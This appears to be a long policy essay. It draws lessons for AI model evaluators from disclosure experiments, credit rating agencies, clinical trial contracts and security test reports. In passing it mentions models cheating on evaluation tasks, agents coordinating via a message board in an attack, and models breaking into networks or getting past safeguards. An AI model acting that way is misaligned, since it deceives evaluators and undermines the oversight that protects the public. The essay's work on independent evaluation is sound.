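Disclosure is supposed to work by making readers more sceptical. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this by asking students to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. The estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Other advisers earned more when it was high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the conflict.

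| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice more biased, by $4.00 on average. The estimators became more sceptical, guessing $6.02 below the advice when they knew about the conflict and $3.35 below it when they did not. That $2.67 difference was too small to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses rose by $1.33. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, or felt that misleading a client was acceptable once the client had been warned.

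Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when clients could also punish their advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure could make advice less biased where advisers were expected to put clients first.

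AI evaluators resemble the advisers in these later studies more than those in the first. They have reputations to lose, and other researchers can test public models and contradict the evaluators' findings. Evaluators can also avoid some conflicts of interest, and having to publish fees, shareholdings and job negotiations gives them a reason to refuse the fee, sell the shares or take the job-seeker off the project.

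It cannot avoid needing access in the same way, so disclosing that tie works only if readers are sceptical enough, and the students in the coin experiment were not. Readers of METR's footnote have an even harder task. They know that METR left out some unflattering claims, but not how many or about which companies, so they can't tell how far to adjust their view of the report.

All these experiments used simple tasks, and nobody has run a comparable one on AI evaluators, though it would not be hard to do. An evaluator could remove the developer's name from a set of transcripts and compare how severely reviewers with and without ties to that developer rated the model's behaviour. It could then repeat the comparison with the name left in. If reviewers with ties became more lenient only when they knew whose model it was, the evaluator would have measured the bias directly.

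## What does the record of credit rating agencies show?

Credit rating agencies have taken fees from the companies they rate since the 1970s, long enough for economists to measure how the fees affected the ratings. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, given as a grade from AAA for the safest debts to D for debts in default. Grades of BBB and above count as "investment grade". Some investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds. An issuer (the company or bank selling the bond) wants a high grade so that it can borrow more cheaply, while most investors want an accurate one.

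### From the reader's money to the issuer's

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book that graded railroad bonds. The grades had no legal force and rested largely on public information. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors demanded a higher return to hold it.

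For decades the agencies earned their money from readers. That became harder once subscribers could cheaply copy a rating and pass it on, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the switch to charging bond issuers coincided with the spread of photocopiers. Investors now read the main agencies' public ratings for free. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond. Agencies had once risked losing subscribers who wanted accuracy if they inflated their grades, but after the switch they risked losing issuers if they were too strict.

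Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its grades rose by about a fifth of a category on average and the difference disappeared. The rise lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. A general change in the economy cannot explain the rise, because it would have affected Moody's grades for the same bonds too.

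Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its grades only where it could expect a larger fee or where the bond was of lower quality, so that the issuer had more to gain. This makes it less likely that the higher grades were simply more accurate because S&P learned more about companies once they became its clients. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, tested this explanation more directly. Firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than similar firms, but they did not default less often. If the agencies had simply come to know these firms better, the firms with better ratings should have defaulted less.

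Going back to charging investors would not obviously help. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings, which issuers pay for, were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, an agency that charged investors. Fitch also charges issuers, but its ratings were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. Investors can also want flattering grades. An insurer that buys a risky bond for its high return can hold less capital against it if the grade is good. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, as expected if it were serving such customers.

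### How rating shopping works

An issuer can show a planned security to several credit rating agencies, learn roughly what grade each would give, then hire the most generous and publish only that grade. Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's, described banks that paid only if they got the rating they wanted, and otherwise adjusted the numbers or went to a competitor. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes him and explains how such shopping can bias published ratings even when every agency is honest.

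Suppose each agency's grade equals the security's true quality plus a random error. The errors average zero, are independent of each other and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An issuer that publishes the highest grade is choosing the largest error. On average, this error is about

- 0.56σ with two agencies,
- 0.85σ with three,
- 1.03σ with four.

Agencies will nearly agree on a simple bond. If the standard deviation of their grades (σ) is 0.2 of a category, the highest of three grades will be only 0.17 of a category too high on average. For a complicated security with σ at 1.5 categories, it will be about 1.3 categories too high. Skreta and Veldkamp use this difference to explain why ratings showed no obvious upward bias until securities became more complex, even though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. In their model, adding agencies makes the problem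 worse because issuers have more opinions to choose from.

Readers see one grade and do not know whether it was the only opinion or the highest of several. If they knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies, they could lower the published grade by 0.85σ. Skreta and Veldkamp found that letting investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias but could destroy the market for information, because an investor who can read a rating that someone else bought has little reason to buy one.

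### Ratings that nobody ordered

Unsolicited ratings, which an agency publishes without the issuer's request or payment, largely prevent ratings shopping for ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn explain that Moody's and S&P rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States. A company that refuses to pay will get a rating anyway, so it cannot hide a poor one by going to another agency.

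Agencies can rate large companies without being hired because those companies publish detailed accounts. An issuer of mortgage securities could prevent an unsolicited rating by withholding the data on the underlying loans. Even for corporate bonds, an agency considers a company's non-public information only if the company pays, so an unsolicited rating may rest on less evidence. When Becker and Milbourn wrote, the public did not know which ratings were unsolicited, so outsiders would have had trouble noticing if an agency gave a company a harsh one to push it into becoming a client.

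### More competition, less informative grades

Regulators and legislators long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more where Fitch's share had grown more.

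In those industries, the two older agencies' grades rose and corresponded less closely to the prices investors paid. S&P's grades also became worse at predicting defaults. Firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were becoming harder to predict. They predicted defaults from companies' accounts, and these predictions were no worse where Fitch was strong. Ratings shopping does not explain the result either, since S&P and Moody's were rating nearly all of the bonds regardless. Becker and Milbourn favor an explanation based on reputation. Careful rating costs money now but brings in future business, and competition makes that business less valuable. Feedback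 is also slow, because many corporate bonds mature ten or twenty years after their first rating.

They did not study mortgage securities, and they cite an opposite result from insurance, where ratings improved after S&P began to compete with a single established agency. They conclude that reputation works best with modest competition. That is a reasonable reading of both results, though they don't say how many agencies that means.

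### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold the right to the repayments in slices. Agencies usually rated the top slice, whose holders were paid first, AAA. In 2011 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007 later fell below investment grade. The subcommittee examined Moody's and S&P in detail and published internal emails in which staff discussed losing deals to a competitor with looser requirements.

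Those emails suggest a problem beyond shopping among honest opinions, because an agency that knows it is losing business may also relax its standards. A January 2025 staff report from the SEC, the US securities regulator, cites research suggesting that shopping pushed agencies to match more lenient rivals (SEC, 2025). If all the agencies relax their standards, publishing the rejected opinions would reveal little, because those would be too favorable as well.

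The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends issuer fees, points out that better-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than worse-rated ones over the following ten years. But ratings can be in the right order and all be too high. If 10% of AAA securities, 20% of A securities and 40% of BBB securities defaulted, the order would be right, but the AAA grade would mislead anyone who took it to mean nearly riskless. A pension fund that may buy only investment-grade bonds needs the grades themselves to be accurate.

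When investors sued, the agencies argued that ratings are opinions about the future, and that the US constitution protects them as it protects newspaper editorials. American courts often accepted this argument for ratings published to everyone, but were less willing to accept it for ratings given only to selected investors. After the Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, the agency also argued that its public statements about its independence were "puffery", too vague for anyone to rely on. The judge let the case go ahead, and S&P settled in 2015 for about $1.4 billion.

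Ratings are opinions, but that does not excuse an agency for giving an opinion it does not hold or for misdescribing how it reached one. An AI evaluator can likewise make an honest mistake about a model's risk, but it still owes readers an accurate account of who paid for the evaluation, who edited the text and what the evaluator saw.

### What the SEC made agencies disclose

US law forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of credit ratings or the methods used to produce them, so its rules cover conflicts of interest, procedures and disclosure. The two most relevant are Rule 17g-5 and Rule 17g-7.

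Part of Rule 17g-5, in force since 2010, was meant to make unsolicited ratings possible for mortgage securities and similar products. An agency hired to rate such a product must tell other registered agencies about the deal and get the issuer to promise to share the same data with them on a restricted website. To discourage browsing, an agency that looks at the data for ten or more securities in a year must rate at least a tenth of them.

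The rule gives competitors the data but no funding to analyze it. In 2013 the SEC told Congress that transparency was increasing because agencies were issuing unsolicited commentary on ratings, according to Private Banker International. This commentary can warn investors that a grade looks too high, but it is less useful than a second rating because a fund whose rules refer to grades cannot use commentary in place of a grade.

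Rule 17g-5 also bans some conflicts and allows others if agencies disclose and manage them. An analyst may not help rate a company whose shares the analyst owns, and people who sell ratings may not help decide them. An agency may not rate a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue unless the SEC grants an exemption. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that the SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption in March 2026. Under a separate rule, when an analyst leaves to work for a company they helped rate, the agency must review the rating. If the prospect of the job influenced the rating, the agency must promptly publish a correction or confirm the rating, and disclose the conflict.

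Under Rule 17g-7, an agency must publish a form with each rating action. The form states:

- the version of the method and the kinds of data the agency used;
- how good the available information was;
- the main assumptions, and how far the rating would change if they were wrong;
- the limitations of the rating, including risks it leaves out;
- conflicts of interest, including who paid.

A person responsible for the rating must also sign a statement that the rating is an independent judgement of the risk and that no other business interest influenced it. The same rule requires agencies to publish their rating histories, so that anyone can compare past ratings with later defaults.

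### What the examiners found

SEC staff examine every registered agency each year. In 2013 they found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, and that four smaller ones had failed to separate analysts from the business side, according to Carrier Management (2013). In the examinations that ended in September 2024, SEC staff still found apparent breaches of the rules at eight of the ten agencies.

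Three problems were serious enough to threaten the quality or objectivity of ratings. At one of the three largest agencies, an analyst voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. A medium-sized agency left out part of its method when rating one entity and didn't notice for about five years. At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales pressed an analyst to act on numerous ratings. The first two agencies reported their own problems, which suggests that their internal checks catch some of them. The small agency disputed that the employee had tried to influence ratings, but admitted that such conversations could look improper.

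The forms were sometimes unreliable too. The same small agency issued some that contained contradictions and others that had the wrong rating or company. One of the largest agencies had left a significant number of ratings out of its published history for several years. That omission is arguably worse than a faulty form, because outsiders need a complete history to judge how good an agency's ratings are.

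These examinations show whether agencies follow the rules, and SEC staff judged that agencies had dealt properly with most earlier recommendations. But the SEC is not allowed to assess the ratings themselves, and an agency could complete every form correctly while still rating too generously, so the examinations cannot show whether disclosure made ratings more accurate.

Some disclosure never reaches the public. In private credit, where funds lend directly to companies, agencies often give a rating and its Rule 17g-7 form only to the borrower or chosen investors. SEC staff think the pressure to please clients is stronger there because outsiders cannot scrutinise the ratings. A study covered in The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) concluded that the ratings behind a growing part of this $1.8 trillion market systematically understate the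 risk.

The agencies dispute such findings. After Fitch accused its smaller competitors of inflating private ratings, one of them, KBRA, replied that Fitch had used data from a report that American insurance regulators had withdrawn months earlier, and that the sample was 109 of 8,152 securities. This objection to the report is fair, but KBRA's own evidence is weaker. KBRA's *Private and Public Ratings* (2026) reports a stability score of 96.1% for the agency's private ratings and 96% for its public ones. An agency that gave a bad loan a good grade and never reviewed it would also score very well, so these scores don't show that the ratings are accurate.

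### Shopping for an AI evaluation

An AI developer could shop for an evaluation in much the same way, by letting three evaluators test a model privately and inviting only the most favourable to publish. Nobody appears to have documented a case, but the conditions that encourage it exist. The developer chooses the evaluators, readers often do not know whom else it approached, and competent evaluators can disagree widely. METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. If three evaluators had each honestly chosen a different treatment, OpenAI could have published the lowest figure without anyone misreporting a result.

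Mählmann's finding about long relationships may apply even to an evaluator that takes no fee, such as METR, which has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports. But METR's criticism of the company has, if anything, become sharper since its first review. Becker and Milbourn's result suggests that adding many new evaluators may not raise standards by itself.

The closest AI equivalent to an unsolicited rating is a test of a model that anyone can download or pay to use. A developer that knows others will test its model after release has less to gain from a flattering report beforehand. Outside testing works less well for systems used only inside a company, because the developer holds the data. Unsolicited ratings of mortgage securities failed because outside raters also lacked the data they needed. An AI version of the data-sharing rule would require a developer that gives one evaluator access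 to give a second one the same access. The second evaluator would still need someone to pay for its work, and the developer would have to trust more people with its secrets.

The largest difference between credit rating and AI evaluation is that investors can check credit ratings against actual defaults. Suppose an agency estimates that each of 2,000 bonds has a 0.1% chance of defaulting within a year. If that is right, about two will default. If the true chance is 1%, about 20 will, and investors will notice, although they may need several years of data because defaults cluster in recessions.

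Suppose two AI evaluators each approve 20 models as safe. Each model the careful evaluator approves has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each model the careless one approves has a 1% chance. The chance of no catastrophe is 98% for the careful evaluator (0.999^20) and 82% for the careless one (0.99^20). Both will probably have a perfect record, so readers will learn almost nothing from their records about which to trust. If reputation failed to keep rating agencies strict when feedback took years, it will be a weaker safeguard for AI evaluators, because the feedback may never come or may come only as a disaster.

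AI evaluators can get some of this feedback by predicting lesser events. METR, for example, forecast how long a task OpenAI's models would be able to complete by April 2026, and readers can compare that forecast with later measurements. An evaluator could also predict how often a released model will cheat or get past its safeguards, and publish all its past predictions with the results. A poor record would be a reason to doubt the evaluator's judgement of catastrophic risk, though a good one would not prove that judgement sound.

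## What does the record of clinical trial contracts show?

Drug companies pay for many clinical trials, and the contracts determine who controls the findings. Unlike a rating agency, which publishes its own grades, a doctor who tests a drug for a company may need the company's permission to publish the results. Researchers have examined hundreds of trial plans for such restrictions. They have also compared the results that companies gave a regulator with those published in journals. Nobody can yet make that comparison for AI evaluations.

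### Who runs a trial, and who sees the results

The sponsor, usually a drug company, starts the trial, funds it and takes legal responsibility. It may hire a contract research organisation, a firm that recruits hospitals, checks their records and assembles the data. The investigators are the doctors who treat the patients and record what happens to them. A written plan, the protocol, sets out what they will measure and how they will analyse it. A separate contract often covers money, ownership of the data and publication.

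When a trial spans many hospitals, each investigator has their own patients' records, but the sponsor or its contractor usually holds the combined data. An investigator who is free to publish may therefore have only part of the trial's data.

Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review the results while the trial is running. They can advise the sponsor to stop if the drug is clearly harmful, or if it works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. This arrangement keeps the interim results from the sponsor, which might otherwise end a trial when it was going badly or when luck made the drug look good.

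Sponsors do not always give up that power. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, examined 42 trials with industry involvement that Danish ethics committees approved in 2012 and 2013. The company could look at the data during the trial in eight of them, and the documents did not make clear whether it could in another 20. It could stop the trial for any reason in 23. METR gave developers two similar powers in its Frontier Risk Report. Each company could read METR's private report about it and then withdraw.

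### Betty Dong and a clause that nobody reviewed

In 1987 Flint Laboratories asked Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with three competing preparations. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, and both sides expected it to perform better than the others. By the end of 1990, Boots Pharmaceuticals had taken over Flint, and Dong had found that the body absorbed all four preparations equally well. Her team calculated that switching to the cheaper ones might save $356 million a year.

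*Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997) describes what happened next. Rennie was a deputy editor of JAMA, the medical journal that had accepted Dong's paper, so was not a neutral party. Boots spent four years attacking the study and complained to the university's leaders. The university investigated twice and found only minor problems. Dong withdrew the paper twelve days before it was due to appear in January 1995.

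The reason was a clause in the contract Dong had signed in 1988, under which data from the study "is not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. Dong had assumed the clause was routine, but it gave Flint a veto, which the university's rules forbade. They allowed a sponsor at most 30 days to comment on a paper, and another 60 if it wanted to file a patent. Nobody at the university had reviewed the contract before Dong signed it. One university lawyer thought the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a later one told the team that the university would not defend them if Boots sued.

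The clause restrained only the researchers. In 1995 company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data, without acknowledging Dong's team, and reached the opposite conclusion. An AI developer has the same advantage if it can block an evaluator's report but still describe the results in its own system card. A contract could remove this advantage by letting the evaluator publish its own account of any result the developer makes public.

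The German company BASF bought Boots's drug business in 1995 and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll. Knoll agreed to let the paper be published in November 1996, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accused the company of misbranding Synthroid. JAMA printed the paper in April 1997, more than six years after the study ended. Rennie doubts that the company would have sued if the university had backed its researchers, because a lawsuit would have brought bad publicity. Nobody tested this, since the researchers feared facing a lawsuit alone.

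### Nancy Olivieri and a clause that did not apply

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, ran two trials of deferiprone with the drug company Apotex. Deferiprone removes the excess iron that builds up in patients who need regular transfusions. In early 1996 Olivieri saw signs that it was losing its effect in some patients, which would leave them at risk of organ damage. The hospital's ethics board accepted that she had to tell patients. When she took steps to tell them, Apotex ended both trials on 24 May 1996 and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else. Apotex disputed the risk and called the matter a scientific disagreement.

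The case is usually remembered for a secrecy clause in the contract that Olivieri and a colleague signed in 1993 for one of the trials, a comparison with the standard drug. The clause required them to keep everything they learned secret until a year after the contract ended, unless Apotex agreed to publication. They could tell a regulator, but only to get the drug approved.

*The Olivieri Report* (2001), an inquiry report published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), found that this clause did not cover the data that showed the warning signs. Those data came from the other trial, which followed patients for longer. Its contract, signed in October 1995, had no secrecy clause and replaced any earlier agreement about those patients. Apotex therefore had no contractual basis for its threats about the data, but the report notes that this played no part in the dispute as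 it developed. A researcher facing a company's lawyers may not be sure which of several agreements applies, and a threat can work even if it would fail in court.

The clause that mattered let Apotex end the long-term trial whenever it chose. Unlike a veto over publication, which hides a finding that already exists, ending a trial prevents researchers from gathering the evidence that would confirm or refute the finding. An AI developer can do the same by withdrawing an evaluator's access, even if the contract guarantees the right to publish.

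Asking the University of Toronto to approve the 1993 contract would not by itself have protected Olivieri. University policy expressly allowed a sponsor to ban publication for 12 months, so the inquiry thought the university would probably have approved the contract. The ethics board had approved only the protocol, which let Apotex review papers but not block them. Readers of an AI evaluation can be misled in the same way if they see a summary of the terms and the contract is stricter.

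CAUT had intervened on Olivieri's side in 1999. An earlier review for the hospital had criticised her for not reporting a second risk, liver damage, to the ethics board. The inquiry found that she had no duty to do so, because the patients were no longer in a trial by then. CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* reports that independent bodies later exonerated her. Regulators in Europe and the United States have since approved deferiprone, but that does not justify the threats, because patients had a right to hear of a possible risk while experts still disagreed about it.

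### How common are such clauses?

Dong and Olivieri became famous because their cases were extreme. To find out how often sponsors held such powers, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) read the protocols of 44 industry trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 (*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*). In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints, so only four had none. The published articles mentioned none of these constraints. The researchers found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004.

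A Danish drug industry body responded by accusing the researchers of scientific misconduct, according to the journalist Gornall in the *BMJ*. But other samples gave similar results. In the 2021 study, 29 of the 32 trials that companies had fully sponsored limited the investigators' right to publish. Across all 42 trials, the company could delay publication in 21, and in 13 the investigators had to comply with its comments, which comes close to letting the company edit the paper. None of the patient consent forms for trials with publication limits mentioned those limits.

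A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 trial protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) let the company reject a manuscript or at least review it. That figure overstates the problem because it includes companies that could only comment on a manuscript. The protocols were often too vague to show which right the company had, so readers learn little about these terms.

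The disclosures in the journal articles are more worrying. Kasenda and colleagues compared 268 protocols with the articles that followed, and 197 of the articles did not mention the publication agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those contained a restriction. The wording of the clause is therefore much better evidence of whether an evaluator was independent than the evaluator's own assurance.

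*Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements With Industry* (Mello and colleagues, 2005; covered in Psychiatric News, 2005) reports a survey of administrators at 107 American medical schools. More than 85% said their office would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. They agreed much less about subtler controls. Half would let the sponsor draft the article, and 41% would let it forbid investigators to share the data with others after the trial. The administrators were describing policy, and actual contracts may be worse. The Olivieri inquiry saw recent clauses, approved by research administrators in Canada and the United States, that were stricter than the 1993 clause.

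### What went missing from the antidepressant literature

The contracts alone do not show that results went unpublished, because a company with a veto might never use it. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) could measure how many results went unpublished in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, because companies seeking approval for a drug must register their trials with the FDA and report the results using the methods they specified beforehand. The researchers looked for journal articles matching the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which included 12,564 patients.

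| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 5 | 3 | 16 | 24 |

A doctor who read every article would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded (48 of 51), but according to the FDA only 51% had (38 of 74). The drugs' average benefit over a placebo also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

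Unpublished trials account for only part of this gap. If the journals had reported all 51 published trials as the FDA judged them, 37 would have been positive, or 73%. The rest of the gap comes from the 11 trials whose articles presented a disappointing result as a good one. Nine of these articles left out the result the protocol had named as the main one, and the other two gave more prominence to something else. Even if every study were published, readers would therefore still need to know what the researchers had planned to measure.

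Turner and colleagues did not examine the contracts and could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The Danish studies show that sponsors often had the power to suppress results, and the FDA's files show that unfavorable results often went unpublished. The two are plausibly linked, but none of these studies traced an unpublished trial to a particular contract clause.

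### How well do the remedies work?

In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors told authors to avoid agreements that limited their access to the data or their control over publication. Two months later, Schulman, Seils and colleagues began asking US medical schools what their contracts contained, for *A national survey of provisions in clinical-trial agreements* (2002). At the typical school, only 1% of the agreements for trials at several hospitals guaranteed authors access to all the data, according to Duke Health, where the researchers worked. The figure was 50% when the school was coordinating the whole trial. Because the survey began so soon after the announcement, it mainly shows what contracts were like before the policy could change them. The Danish trials from 2012 and 2013 suggest that the restrictions were still in use a decade later.

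Editors can refuse a paper, but they have little influence over a company that never submits one. Registration addresses this by listing a trial publicly before it starts, with its design and the main outcome it will measure. Leading journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005. Paludan-Müller and colleagues could not find 794 of 1,401 approved Danish trials (57%) in any of three registries. Some of those trials may have been registered, since the official website gave too few details to match them reliably.

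A 2007 US law goes further by requiring sponsors of many trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing. This gets round the veto because the requirement applies whatever the sponsor's contract with the investigators says. Yet an FDA review found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials past their deadline, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Report Clinical Trial Results* (2026). The figure excludes the earliest safety trials and small feasibility studies of devices. On 30 March the FDA (2026) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

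Most sponsors do post their results, which is a far better record than that of the editors' policy on data access. The FDA could count the missing results only because the trials were on a register. Nobody knows how many AI evaluations took place, so nobody can calculate what share went unreported.

The newest remedy is ICH E6(R3), a revision of the international guidance on good clinical practice that regulators and drug companies agreed on in January 2025. It treats timely registration and public posting of results as part of a trial's transparency. It also says that sponsors should not have exclusive control of the data that investigators record, so that nobody can alter the data undetected. But it leaves publication policy to the protocol or a separate agreement, so a sponsor could follow the guidance and still keep a veto over publication in the contract. The guidance is too recent for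 useful figures on compliance.

### What AI evaluators could borrow

An evaluator could register a test before running it, stating the model, the question, the main measure and the rule for awkward cases. Announcing a test is enough to make a missing report informative, as the earlier example about silence showed. Registering the main measure would also guard against switching it later, as Turner and colleagues found had happened in 11 articles. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, but METR published the alternatives and said which rule it normally used. If a less careful evaluator had not registered its rule, readers could not tell whether it had chosen the rule before or after seeing the result.

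AI tests are harder to specify in advance than drug trials. A drug stays the same while doctors test it, but OpenAI changed the checkpoint during METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and then warned of a bug. Drug trial investigators can amend a protocol and record when they did so. An AI evaluator could likewise keep a dated log of changes and note whether it had seen any results before each one.

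Much of the best evaluation work is also exploratory. Nobody could have registered a plan to study the message board that OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face attack, because nobody outside the company knew it existed. But an evaluator who watches a model break into a network has shown that the model can do it, even without a registered plan. Registration matters most for rates and for claims that a model cannot or does not do something, because an evaluator could produce those by running many tests and reporting only the reassuring ones.

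A detailed public plan could also spoil a test by letting a developer train its model for that test. The evaluator could instead publish the question and the measure, and leave the test items with a third party until the work is finished.

The University of California's rule is a reasonable model for a right to publish. The sponsor gets a fixed time to comment and a fixed extension for a stated reason, after which the researcher may publish. Trials offer less guidance on hazardous findings. Unlike a report that a drug does not work, a published prompt that gets a model to help make a weapon might endanger people. An evaluator's right to publish would have to cover its conclusions and the general reasons for them, with dangerous details going only to the developer and a suitable government body. Olivieri's 1993 contract allowed contact with regulators only to help get the drug approved, so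 an evaluator's contract should let it warn the government body about any serious danger.

Researchers in a dispute with a sponsor also need someone to pay their lawyers. Dong worked for a large university but gave way when it refused to defend her. Olivieri was able to continue partly because a doctors' mutual defence organisation paid for legal help; the hospital did not promise financial support until January 1999. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff would be in a weaker position against a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Developers could promise in the contract not to sue over anything the evaluator publishes in good faith after the review period, or funders could set aside money for the evaluator's defence before the work begins.

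## What does the practice of security test reports show?

Companies hire outsiders to run penetration tests, in which the testers imitate real attackers to find ways around a computer system's security. The company usually owns the testers' report, much as a drug company may own the data from a trial. Other researchers look for software faults without being invited, and some publish their findings on a date that the software's maker cannot veto. AI evaluators who work under contract are more like the hired testers.

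### From scoping to retest

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) sets out how a security test should run. It is a guide from the US standards agency NIST, written mainly for federal bodies.

The client and the testers begin by agreeing on rules of engagement. These set out which systems the testers may attack and which they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the client thinks too important to risk. They also cover the permitted methods and hours, and what happens if the testers cause damage. They authorise acts that the client's policies would normally forbid, such as breaking into a server. The guide's template has a section for assumptions and limitations. Because both sides write these down before anyone knows what the test will find, readers have more reason to believe them than limitations that first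 appear beside an awkward result.

The testers then gather information, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Once they get into one machine, they use it to look for a way into others. Their report describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a fix.

Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge several reasons a test can miss faults. Testers, unlike attackers, have to stop on an agreed date. Attacking a copy of a live system is safer than attacking the original, but the two usually differ, so testers may miss faults that exist only in the original. Administrators sometimes tighten their settings before a test and loosen them afterwards, so many organisations also run unannounced tests. An AI developer could similarly monitor its models more closely while embedded evaluators are present, and evaluators who arrive on an agreed date would find this hard to detect.

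After the client makes its fixes, the testers can attack again to check them. The guide says this verifies a fix only if the testers repeat the original test exactly. A cheaper option is for the client's staff to sign a document saying what they have fixed, but then the client is relying on their word.

### The full report and the letter

An invented example shows how much can disappear between the report and the customer. A company that sells payroll software hires testers for ten days. They may attack a copy of its web application, but not its payment server or its mobile app. After a retest, their report contains this table:

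| Finding | Severity | Client's response | Status at retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any user can open other people's payslips by changing a number in the web address | High | Added a permission check | Fixed |
| Administrators can log in with only a password | Medium | Plans a second login step next year | Open |
| The application uses an old component with known faults | Medium | Updated one of two servers | Partly fixed |
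| Error messages reveal software versions | Low | Accepts the risk | Not fixed |

A table like this shows which faults the testers confirmed as fixed and which the client has only promised to fix. But few customers would see it. Scarfone and colleagues expect the report to go to senior security staff and the people who run the systems. The client's lawyers may require the testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, and some organisations bar outside testers from accessing the test data after they deliver the report. Secrecy is reasonable while faults remain unfixed, because the report would help an attacker.

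Some clients let testing firms such as Trail of Bits, Cure53 and NCC Group publish full reports. Others give customers only an attestation letter, a short statement from the testers that a test took place. In the payroll example, it might read:

> We tested the company's web application in March. The company has fixed all high-severity findings.

Both sentences are true. The company could then put "independently audited" on its website without lying, but if it leaves out the scope, date and results, a customer will probably assume that the testers examined the payment server. The customer will not know that two medium-severity faults remain at least partly open, or that the company has rewritten half of the application since March.

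The same thing can happen to an AI evaluation when a developer announces that outsiders have tested its model. For example, readers mistook METR's early work on GPT-4 for an audit. A letter that also listed the version tested, the exclusions and the number of open findings at each severity could prevent most of the confusion without giving an attacker much help.

### Deadlines for fixing faults

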